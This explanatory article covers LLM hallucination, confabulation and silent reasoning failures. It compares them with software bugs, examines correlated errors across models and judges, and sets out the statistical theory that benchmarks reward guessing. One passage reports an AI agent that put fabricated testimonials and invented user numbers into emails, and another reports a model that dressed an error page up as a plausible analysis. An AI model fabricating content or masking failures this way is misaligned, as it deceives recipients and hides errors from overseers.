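# Hallucinations, confabulation and silent reasoning failures in large language models as a distinct kind of risk

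## What the terms mean and how a language model produces an answer

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, as do tools that write software or send email with little supervision. Most of what they produce is fluent and much of it is correct. Some of it is false or rests on a faulty step of reasoning, but looks the same as correct text. The best-known form of this failure is usually called hallucination.

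In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-source model, for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai of OpenAI, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All were wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn. The contradiction would alert anyone who saw all three answers, but someone who asked only once would see a single date in the right format.

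### From text to answer

Engineers make a language model in two stages. The first, pretraining, starts with a network whose weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its output) are random. The training program has the network predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a stretch of text. When the prediction is wrong, the program adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. The blogger Scott Alexander, who describes these steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, stresses that the network is still guessing after trillions of tokens. The words "I went out with my friend Mr." don't reveal which surname follows, so "Smith" is about the best guess any model can make.

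During training, the network learns a great deal about how words go together. Fisher (2024), a philosopher, compares the result to a map with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where "dog" and "cat" might have the same position on a dimension for being pets but different positions on a dimension for the noise they make. Truth affects this process only indirectly, through how often people write something. People write that the capital of France is Paris far more often than they write that it is Berlin, so the true sentence becomes more probable. Where people have written little, or have mostly repeated a mistake, frequency is a poor guide to truth.

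Post-training, the second stage, turns this predictor of text into an assistant. Human trainers judge its responses, and engineers adjust the weights to make the kinds they prefer more likely. This makes falsehoods rarer. Kalai and colleagues cite work in which such methods reduced conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. But post-training doesn't add a step that checks facts, and they also argue that the usual tests of models give a lucky guess a higher score than no answer.

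When a user types a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. After "The dog barks at the", both "cat" and "postman" are good candidates. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most probable one. This element of chance is why one prompt could yield three birthdays. Suppose a model has no information about a birthday and spreads its probability evenly over the year. A date picked this way is wrong 364 times out of 365, but the user sees the same plain date as if the model had put nearly all its probability on that day.

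Nothing in this loop compares the sentence with the world. The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater emphasize this in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, and they are right about basic generation. However, developers can attach a checker, meaning anything outside the model that can reject a wrong output, such as a database lookup or a suite of software tests. Kalai and colleagues also point to evidence that a model's internal activity carries some information about whether a statement is accurate, though the basic procedure does not guarantee that this information affects the answer.

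Many newer models write out their reasoning, also called chain of thought, before they answer; OpenAI's *o1 system card* describes an early commercial example. The model generates this text token by token like any other, so it is not a direct record of the computation. When the text fails to reflect what determined the answer, researchers call the reasoning unfaithful. A model can also work as an agent, which means it acts over many steps through tools such as a browser, a terminal or a database. The model writes a command, software carries it out, and the result is added to the text from which the model continues. A false statement early in that text can affect everything the agent does later.

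### Hallucination, confabulation and silent reasoning failure

A hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is false or that its sources do not support. Some hallucinations are wrong about the world. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, without web search, the chatbots gave three different titles, years and universities, and none had the right title or year. Other hallucinations are not supported by a text the user supplied. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a model's summary saying the regulator rejected it. Specialists call errors against the supplied text intrinsic, and errors against outside reality or the training data extrinsic. They describe related properties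 as faithfulness, which is agreement with the input, and factuality, which is agreement with the facts. A summary that adds a true fact missing from the article is factual but unfaithful.

Confabulation here mainly means an invented account that fills a gap, including a model's false account of its own actions or reasoning. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes agents that sent promotional emails to strangers. One of them, Claude Sonnet 3.7, included testimonials from teachers who did not exist. It also made up user numbers, filling the place where a persuasive email would give such figures. In its written reasoning, it gave only the numbers' purpose, which was to demonstrate relevance.

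Other authors define confabulation differently. The US standards agency NIST, in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), uses the word for hallucination in general, including any false content that a system presents with confidence and any output that departs from the prompt or contradicts what the system wrote earlier. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses it only for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In its example, a model given identical instructions sometimes names the right protein variant as the target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes names a neighbouring one. Kalai's three birthdays count as confabulation under any of these definitions, but a popular misconception that a model repeats every time counts only under NIST's.

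The narrow definition is useful in practice because asking the question again exposes arbitrary errors. It often does not expose silent reasoning failures, which are wrong inferences or skipped steps that leave a normal-looking output and trigger no error signal. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Both people and models may answer "two" and miss that the story is about Noah.

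Coding agents can repeat such an error across many attempts. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) examined tasks on which an agent kept submitting a faulty repair with no sign of trouble, and found that the five faulty repairs for each task were nearly identical. The agent had misread the problem in the same way each time, so its consistency was not evidence that the repair was correct. Comparing its answer with a second model's would expose only some of these errors. GPT-5 and Llama 4 both failed silently on about half of the tasks where either did. Seven tasks caused silent failures in at least three of the four models, and sixteen others did so in only one.

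Some researchers reserve the term "silent reasoning failure" for correct answers that rest on invalid reasoning, as *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) does. These failures are even harder to notice, because anyone who grades only the final answer will count them as successes until the same faulty method gives a wrong answer to another problem.

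Whether a failure is silent also depends on what the observer can see. The probabilities behind each token may show signs of an error that the finished text does not. *How Language Models Fail* (2026), a study of wrong answers, looks for such signs and separates cases in which the model commits to a wrong path early from cases in which its uncertainty keeps building to the end. A user who reads the answer in a chat window can't see either pattern.

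The categories overlap, and a single answer can fall into all of them. Kalai and colleagues asked chatbots how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The correct answer is one, but DeepSeek-V3 returned 2 or 3 over ten trials, and other chatbots went as high as 7. Each of these wrong answers contradicts the word in the prompt, so it is a hallucination against the source. It is also a silent reasoning failure, because the failed count looks like a successful one. Since the number changed from trial to trial, it is also a confabulation in the narrow sense of an arbitrary answer. By contrast, when two errors cancel out and produce a correct sum, the reasoning has failed but the conclusion is true.

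### Abstention and calibration

The right response to the birthday question was abstention, which means declining to answer or saying that one does not know. Fisher reports that in October 2023, when prompted about the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond, ChatGPT responded with a cheerful story about the incident. In November, it answered the same prompt by saying that no record of such an incident existed. Fisher took this as a sign that the system had begun to check its output, but left the cause open. Two replies cannot establish the cause, because the product's inner workings are secret and chance alone might explain the difference. A model that always abstained would never state a falsehood, but it would be useless.

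To abstain at the right moments, a system needs to estimate how likely it is to be right. Calibration is how closely its confidence, whether stated or internal, matches how often it is right. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* gives the example of a calibrated weather forecaster: when the forecast is a 30% chance of rain, it rains on 30% of such days. A well-calibrated system can still give mostly wrong answers. The imaginary model above, which spreads its probability evenly over the year, is perfectly calibrated about the birthday and almost always wrong. Its fault is in how it turns probability into text, because it states a date with a 1 in 365 chance of being right as if it were certain.

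### The dispute over the word

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a perception without a stimulus, such as hearing a voice when nobody is speaking. A language model perceives nothing, so Vannacci (2026), in *Borrowing Carefully*, objects that the word wrongly locates the error in perception. De Boer and colleagues find the term more fitting for speech-recognition software, which takes in sound and sometimes transcribes words that nobody said. Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that the term also misrepresents the cause of the error. When Macbeth sees a dagger in the air, his normally reliable perception has failed. Calling a chatbot's errors hallucinations suggests that it too is a reliable system that occasionally fails, although the same process produces its true and false sentences. The term also encourages people to blame the machine.

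Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, propose replacing "hallucination" with "confabulation". In people with certain memory disorders, confabulation means filling gaps in recollection with invented detail, which they usually believe, with no wish to deceive. Smith and colleagues prefer the word because it describes making up content without implying consciousness. That seems too generous to the term, since De Boer and colleagues, who also prefer it for language models, describe human confabulation as a breakdown within a conscious system and limit the comparison to outward behaviour. NIST records complaints that "hallucination" and "fabrication" ascribe human traits to machines, and a term for a symptom of human memory disorders is open to much the same complaint. The term also implies a need for supervision, because someone else has to check a confabulating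 patient's story even though the patient isn't lying. Smith and colleagues want human oversight of medical AI for much the same reason.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater prefer the term "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as speech by someone who does not care whether it is true. They attribute the problem to chatbots being designed to produce convincing text, and they call the output bullshit even when it is correct. They also chose the word to keep responsibility with people, warning in Scientific American that talking about machines as if they had minds of their own may draw blame away from programmers and users.

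Fisher accepts part of this argument but finds a gap in it. If a model has no mind, it is doubtful that it says anything, any more than the wind says "shhh" in the trees, and something that says nothing cannot be indifferent to the truth of what it says. Fisher therefore removes indifference from the definition. To bullshit is to answer a factual question with content that has not first been assessed for truth or falsity. Models can do this, but with suitable guardrails they need not. This definition is better because it makes the charge depend on the particular system. The philosophers also claim that there is little reason to link the output to any internal representation, which fits poorly with the evidence on internal signals of accuracy that Kalai and colleagues cite.

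Alexander calls hallucinations "shameless guesses" and attributes them to the incentives of training. A pupil who doesn't know who invented the cotton gin could write "Thomas Edison", and such guesses would occasionally earn a point. Embarrassment keeps most pupils from doing this, but pretraining has no equivalent. Alexander first wanted to call the errors lies, because researchers find that features related to deception are active inside a model while it hallucinates. Friends talked him out of it, arguing that the model has no better answer to hide. On this view, the responsibility lies with developers, who have not yet made what training rewards match what users need. The phrase fits the birthday example very well, but it fits the coding agents in *Confident and Wrong* much less, since an agent that writes the same faulty repair five times in a row does not seem to be guessing.

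## How these failures differ from ordinary software bugs

Engineers who study dependability, or how far a computer system deserves trust, describe a breakdown as a chain of events. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) calls the cause a fault, such as a mistake in a program's code. When the faulty part runs, it can produce an error, which is a wrong value in the system's internal state. If the wrong value reaches the output, users receive incorrect service, which is called a failure. Many chains stop before that point, because a fault lies dormant until some input activates it, and a program may overwrite a wrong value before anything uses it.

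For their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. One student's program passed three points to a routine but gave the second point the vertical coordinate of the first. The fault was one wrong letter, an i where a j belonged, and the resulting error was a point in the wrong place. The error caused a failure in 1,297 of a million tests and did no visible harm in the rest.

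The last step of this chain, the failure, is easy to identify in a language model. When DeepSeek-V3 returned a false birthday without any warning, it produced what Avižienis and colleagues would call an unsignaled content failure. (They use "silent failure" for a system that delivers nothing at all, which is almost the opposite of a silent reasoning failure.) The fault that starts the chain is harder to identify, because the software that runs the network did its arithmetic correctly. One could call the weights the fault, or the training text, or the way developers scored the model's answers. Any of these fits the definition, since a fault is whatever investigators judge the cause to be, but none of them helps a developer find what to repair.

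### Property by property

The students worked from a document that specified the right output for every input. Each test produced 241 true-or-false values, and a program failed if any of them differed from those of a carefully tested reference program. Language models often do work for which nobody could write such a document. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. To measure the models' errors, they rated 450 of the pairs by hand, and they concede that such ratings are subjective. A factual question, such as when Kalai's birthday is, has one right answer, but a tester has to find it outside the system.

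Knight and Leveson traced the failures of their students' programs to 45 faults, each in a specific part of the code. A model's false sentence can't be traced to a fault in this way, because it comes from a calculation over a vast number of weights that nobody set by hand. Researchers can find internal features that are active while a model hallucinates, but an active feature is not itself a mistake, as a wrong letter in a program is.

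This section compares ordinary software bugs with failures in the model itself, not with faults in the code it writes. A faulty program written by a model contains an ordinary fault that a developer can find and correct. Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025) report in *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* that hallucinations in code are hard even to distinguish from plain mistakes, because both appear as incorrect output.

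The program with the wrong letter gave the same result whenever it received the same input, but a model may give different results. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on 14 models five times on each task, with the temperature set to zero wherever the model allowed it so that the software would always pick the most probable token. Agents that could solve a task still often failed to do so consistently. Part of the reason is that computers round the results of additions, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and that order can change with the load on the server. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the text then develops differently.

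Some ordinary software bugs trigger an explicit error. For example, if a program tries to take the square root of a negative number, the computer raises an exception, and the program stops unless it has code to handle it. A language model that produces a false date triggers no such error, because the false date is as valid a string of tokens as the true one. A model can even hide an error that another component has reported. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a model that turned an error page into a plausible industry analysis.

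How a fault can be repaired depends on where it is located. Knight and Leveson could switch their corrections on selectively, and changing the i to a j affects only results that depend on that coordinate. A developer who trains a model further to correct one birthday adjusts weights that also contribute to other answers, and has to test whether those answers have changed. Adding a database lookup for birthdays is a more local repair, but it doesn't change the model.

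Finally, a tester wants to know what one result implies about similar inputs. Someone reading a conventional program can see which inputs follow the same path through the code and test a few from each group. Testers can't group a model's inputs this way. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a customer who gets help after writing "I want to cancel my subscription" but not after writing "please end my plan". They rewrote each task's instructions in five equivalent ways and found that sensitivity to wording varied substantially between models. Most of the same models coped well with deliberately introduced technical faults, such as a tool timing out. Engineers used to conventional software would probably expect the reverse.

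### Ordinary software also fails quietly

Conventional software can also fail silently. The program with the wrong letter passed 200 acceptance tests, raised no exception, and then failed about once in 770 cases. Another student forgot to set a function's result on one path, so the function returned whatever was in that part of memory. The result was acceptable on some calls and wrong on others.

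Most faults in mature software may be intermittent. In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, Gray (1985) studied failures of Tandem's fault-tolerant computers and distinguished Bohrbugs, which reappear whenever the same operation runs, from Heisenbugs, which disappear on a retry. Testing removes most Bohrbugs before release, but Heisenbugs survive because they depend on rare conditions, such as two processes accessing the same data at the wrong moment. In the error logs of several dozen systems, Gray counted 132 software faults, only one of which recurred when a backup process repeated the work.

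Gray's logs are strong evidence against treating irregular failures as special to language models. They are weaker evidence about silent failures, because a fault entered the logs only after a process had detected it and stopped. Tandem's engineers wrote their modules to be "fail-fast", meaning that each module checks its inputs, intermediate results and outputs and halts if something is wrong. Retrying works in such a system because a detected fault triggers the retry and the program is correct under most conditions. If a language model hasn't learned a person's birthday, retrying will only produce more guessed dates.

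Hardware errors can also go undetected, as when a memory chip flips a stored bit or a processor miscalculates. Engineers call this silent data corruption. The usual defence is redundant information, such as a checksum, a short number calculated from the data that shows whether the data changed in transit. This kind of check can't verify a language model's new answer to an open question, because there is no correct original to compare it with.

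A silent reasoning failure probably most resembles gray failure, in which a component degrades while its monitors report that it is healthy. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) attributes the major availability breakdowns in cloud computing more to such subtle faults than to components that simply stop. A 2017 blog post on the paper, also titled *Gray failure*, quotes examples such as randomly lost network packets and unreliable reading and writing of data. Huang and colleagues call the key feature differential observability, meaning that a problem affects applications but the failure detectors may miss it. They recommend narrowing the gap between what different components register as failure. That helps when the application can detect that something is wrong, for instance because its requests take too long. But a person who reads a false birthday in a model's answer notices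 nothing unusual. Ordinary bugs can also go unnoticed in this way, as when an operator receives a wrong launch decision from a program with a wrong letter in it.

Language models fail more quietly and irregularly than conventional software, but the difference is one of degree. Their lack of a specification is also a difference of degree, since Avižienis and colleagues already allow for specifications that describe the wrong thing and add that failures can be subjective and disputed. These differences can still be large, since a developer can write a fail-fast check for the square root of a negative number far more easily than one for a false biography.

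Finding and repairing the cause of these failures differs in kind from debugging ordinary software. Even a Heisenbug that takes a long time to find is somewhere in the program text, in an instruction that doesn't do what it should, whereas nobody wrote an instruction that makes a model give 3 July as Kalai's birthday. Repairing conventional software also carries risk, and Gray cites a Tandem study that recommended installing a fix only if the bug was causing outages. But an engineer can usually read what a conventional software fix changes. The difference is less clear-cut when predicting results on similar inputs. Conventional programs can also behave very differently on similar inputs, as the 200 passed tests show, but their text gives a tester some basis for grouping inputs.

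| Property | Conventional program | Language model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Usually written, sometimes vague or wrong | Exact for some tasks, missing for many | Degree |
| Location of the cause | A place in the program text | Learned weights that nobody set by hand | Kind |
| Same input, same failure | Often, but intermittent faults are common | Sometimes, even at temperature zero | Degree |
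| Signal | Exceptions and built-in checks catch some failures | Rare unless developers add a checker | Degree |
| Repair | A change whose reach an engineer can usually read | Retraining alters weights that other answers share | Kind |
| Similar inputs | The code shows which inputs share a path | No readable grouping, and wording matters | Mostly kind |

### Redundancy and shared mistakes

Engineers who can't remove a fault can try to tolerate it by having several systems do the same work. Identical copies help against hardware faults because components tend to break at different times, but copies of a program share its mistakes. N-version programming is meant to avoid this by having separate teams write programs from the same specification. The programs run in parallel, and the system uses the majority output. If each of three programs fails once in a thousand cases and their failures are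 independent, two or more will fail on the same case about three times in a million.

The calculation depends on programs failing independently, an assumption Knight and Leveson set out to test. Nine of their 27 programmers studied at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California at Irvine, and the researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another. Six of the programs never failed in a million tests, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If the programs failed independently, the probability of two or more failing on the same input would be 1 minus the probability that none fails and minus the probability that exactly one does. Using each program's own failure rate, this gives about 126 joint failures over a million tests. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255, a gap of about 100 standard deviations, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once.

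As far as anyone could tell, the programmers had not copied from each other, and the shared faults that the researchers examined first all involved programs from both universities. Some programmers had misunderstood the same geometry. A program can check whether three points lie on a line by measuring the angle they form, which may be 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. One of these programs failed 231 times as a result and another failed 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, or that faults caused by common misconceptions are the most likely to survive testing.

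Proponents of the method attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses some of them of misdescribing it. Knight and Leveson had claimed only that their result held for one application, and they wrote that several versions might still be more reliable than one, though less so than the theory predicts. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli, goes further and argues that no experiment can justify assuming that versions fail independently at the reliability that life-critical software needs.

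Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) gave the same specification to AI agents. The study combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the acceptance test. Of these, 27 never failed in a million test cases. The others failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if their failures were independent. Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometrical mistake. They were supposed to find the smallest circle that encloses three points, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' agents.

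Voting still reduced failures. When Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs, the mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group only 419 times, so voting had removed most of the failures caused by isolated faults. But the groups that failed at all did so about 416 times on average, close to the worst case. When two members of a group had the shared fault, the third could not outvote them.

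### How often different models make the same mistake

The same scheme is attractive for language models, because a second opinion from another company's model costs little. Kim and colleagues measured how independent such opinions are, using multiple-choice answers from 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On the first leaderboard, the two models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random choice is a low baseline, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others to any test-taker. Whatever the reason for a shared mistake, though, someone who relies on a second model to catch errors will miss it.

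Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed in their errors more often. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, chose the same wrong option in more than 99.8% of cases, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

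Later work finds the same pattern in the most capable models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested models as judges that decide which of two responses is better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91–93% of the time on one set of examples. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors. A standard formula treats n judges with average correlation r as equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges, so these three count as 1.41.

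These judges also erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two independent judges each erred on 8% of cases, both would be wrong on 0.64% of them. At 7.7 times that rate, both are wrong on about 5% of cases, so when one judge is wrong, the other is wrong too about 60% of the time. The majority verdict of the three was right in 93.3% of cases, barely better than their individual average of 92%.

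Combining models has also helped little on other tasks. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were worth about two independent ones, and that adding judges beyond the fifth made almost no difference. When small models made rough numerical estimates, the errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59, according to *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026). At that correlation, 30 estimates work out to 1.65 independent ones, so averaging leaves most of the error in place. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of the 15.

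Choosing models for their diversity does not always make a panel's verdicts more accurate. Hossain and colleagues found that the most capable models shared few errors with five much weaker open-weight models. Combining six strong judges with the five weak ones doubled the effective number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority verdict was right in 91.5% of cases, compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges alone. On a harder set of examples about safety, the mixed panel did best, with 71.3% against 68.0%. Adding weaker judges makes the panel's errors more independent but also adds more mistakes, so whether it helps depends on the task.

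*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested checking more directly by having one model audit verdicts that other models had proposed. An auditor from a different model family did not share fewer errors with the judge. Replacing the judge's verdicts with audited ones gained 10 points where the two sets of errors were least similar and 3 points where they were most similar. The result is only suggestive because the test covered six arrangements and two judges, but it fits the other evidence that measured overlap in errors is a better guide to choosing an auditor than who developed it.

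A second model is still useful if people treat its agreement as much weaker evidence than its disagreement. When two models give incompatible answers to a factual question, at least one is wrong, so the disagreement reveals a failure that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Conventional engineering has long used this kind of comparison. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, in which two programs controlled the slats and flaps and the system disconnected if their outputs diverged, and a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red if its programs disagreed. Some engineers had also proposed testing safety-critical software by running two versions and accepting every output on which they agreed, but that test cannot detect a fault that both versions share.

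The same happens when developers use one model to grade another. Kim and colleagues found that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake, so it overrates weaker models, especially those from its own company. It also underrates stronger models, because it marks right answers as wrong on questions it gets wrong itself. Where a database or a test suite exists, it is a better checker because its mistakes have different causes from the model's, but it covers only what someone has put into it. Where neither exists, Kim and colleagues advise measuring each judge's error on each model, using questions with known answers. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small set of trusted examples, which can reveal mistakes that all the judges share.

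## The theory of why training produces confident falsehoods

Statistics can explain why a model trained in the usual way would invent a date for Kalai's birthday. Kalai and colleagues set out the argument in 2025, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a revised version in Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They argue that pretraining pushes a model towards stating falsehoods even if every sentence in its training text is true. Post-training could correct this, but the tests developers use to judge their models reward guessing.

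### Generating true statements and recognising them

The first part of the argument concerns base models, which have only been through pretraining. Kalai and colleagues start with a finite set of plausible texts, which leaves out gibberish, and divide it into valid texts, V, and errors, E. For hallucinations, E contains every plausible text with at least one falsehood, while "I don't know" counts as valid. The training text follows a probability distribution p, which they assume contains no errors. Real training text contains many, so real models should do worse. The base model is a second distribution, p̂, and its error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ gives to texts in E.

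They then compare writing with a task they call Is-It-Valid, in which a classifier sees a text and has to label it valid or an error. Half of the test items come from the training distribution, so they are valid, and the other half are random picks from E. Any language model can serve as the classifier, because software can usually calculate the probability that the model gives to a text. The rule is to answer "valid" if this probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and "error" otherwise. The share of items that the rule gets wrong is err_iiv. The theorem is:

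err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid texts, so |V|/|E| is small whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The last term, δ (delta), measures miscalibration. For the group of texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, δ is the gap between how often the model produces texts from the group and how often they occur in the training distribution.

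The proof considers the classifier's two kinds of error, accepting a false text and rejecting a true one. Each false text makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the classifier accepts it only if the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, so each one accepted adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's. Suppose instead that the classifier rejects true texts that make up 30% of the training distribution, which is 15% of the test. A calibrated model also draws about 30% of its output from texts at or below the 1/|E| threshold. True texts can fill very little of that 30%, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Nearly all of it must therefore be false, which is again about twice the classifier's error.

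In the birthday example, the bound is very close to the model's actual error rate. The model again spreads its probability evenly over the year, giving each date 1/365. One date is right and 364 are wrong, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date falls just below it, and the classifier rejects them all. It is right about the false dates but wrong about the true one, which makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. If the true date is the only valid answer, the model must err at least 1 − 1/364 of the time, or 99.73%. Its actual error rate, 364/365, also rounds to 99.73%. Counting "I don't know" as a second valid answer lowers the bound slightly, to 99.45%.

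A model that always writes "I don't know" never errs. If the training text always states the date, this model constantly produces a sentence that the training text never contains, so its δ is 1 and the bound drops below zero, where it places no limit on the error rate. A program that only repeats its training documents also avoids errors, but its δ is the share of true text that those documents lack. The theorem therefore shows that a model can't be both calibrated and free of errors when valid texts are hard to recognise, not that every language model must err.

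### Why pretraining keeps miscalibration small

The argument therefore depends on δ being small in real base models. Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text, which is low when the model gives high probability to what people wrote. Suppose the texts above the threshold make up 60% of real text but 70% of the model's output. Multiplying their probabilities by a number s slightly below 1, and adjusting the rest so that the total stays at 1, would lower the cross-entropy. Kalai and colleagues show that the slope of the cross-entropy at s = 1 is equal in size to δ, which is 0.1 here. If the slope isn't zero, this simple change can still improve the model, so training any model flexible enough to make it should result in a small δ.

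This is a weak form of calibration, since a model that gives every text the same probability also has a δ of zero. But there is evidence that real base models meet stricter standards. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to its answers closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but matched it less closely after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that adjusts the weights according to scores for the model's responses.

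### Facts that appear once

How often a base model errs depends on how much is missing from its training data. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives a way to estimate this for arbitrary facts, which follow from no rule. Its example is a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. People write many such posts, so a good predictor of text should give sentences like this a fair probability. That helps a phone suggest "sandwich" after "tuna". But if the same model generates such a post, the lunch it describes almost certainly never happened.

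The estimate goes back to Alan Turing. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them belong to species caught only once, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%. In the same way, the share of training facts that appear exactly once estimates how much of future true text will consist of facts the model has never seen. A calibrated model gives about that much probability to statements outside its training data. Since the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, nearly all of this probability goes to falsehoods. If half of all posts about lunches appear once, about half of the lunches the model describes will be invented. The model may well have memorised the facts it saw once, but their number indicates how many others it missed.

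Kalai and colleagues extended this result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". Let N be the number of training examples and sr the singleton rate, which is the share of examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. They summarise the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The correction terms can matter, however. For a perfectly calibrated model and a billion examples, they take off about one percentage point, leaving 19%. For a million examples they take off about 12 points, leaving 8%. The theorem also has a companion that limits the damage: some calibrated models err at no more than roughly the singleton rate, so missing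 facts alone don't force a higher rate than that. Kalai and colleagues report in Nature that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the link between hallucination, singletons and calibration.

The result is consistent with the fact that models rarely get national capitals or Einstein's birthday wrong, since these appear many times in the training text. It does not account well for invented references, which are among the best-known hallucinations. Researchers list their papers on websites and CVs, and other people cite them, so few references should appear only once in the training text. Kalai and Vempala acknowledged this problem and suggested that a model may have too little capacity to store every title along with everything else.

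The broader theorem also covers poor models, which can't represent a pattern well even when the data contain it. A trigram model, an old kind of language model, predicts each word from the previous two. It can't tell whether a sentence ending in "completely out of" began with "She lost it" or "He lost it", so if both are equally common, it will choose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time. Counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" is hard for a similar reason, because a modern language model receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing, gets the count right by first spelling the word out. The coding agents that misread a task in the same way five times running probably also fit this category, but the theory doesn't include an estimate of how often that should happen.

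This work also defines facts narrowly. *Innovation* (2026), which extends Kalai and Vempala's framework, points out that the framework has no notion of truth based on meaning. A fact is any statement that the source of the training text could contain. If the source is Wikipedia, a true statement missing from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues define valid texts separately, but they assume that the training text contains only valid texts. Their theorem therefore does not cover popular misconceptions, which they discuss only informally, as "garbage in, garbage out".

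### Why tests reward guessing

Post-training could remove many of these errors by teaching a model to abstain. Most benchmarks discourage abstaining because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. If a guess has probability q of being right, its expected score is q, while "I don't know" always scores 0, so guessing has a higher expected score whenever q is above zero. A model that guesses the birthdays of 365 strangers will, on average, score one point and state 364 falsehoods, while a model that abstains will score 0.

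Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong, because it declined to answer 63.2% of the questions. Most people would rather rely on GPT-5-mini, but a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would put o4-mini first.

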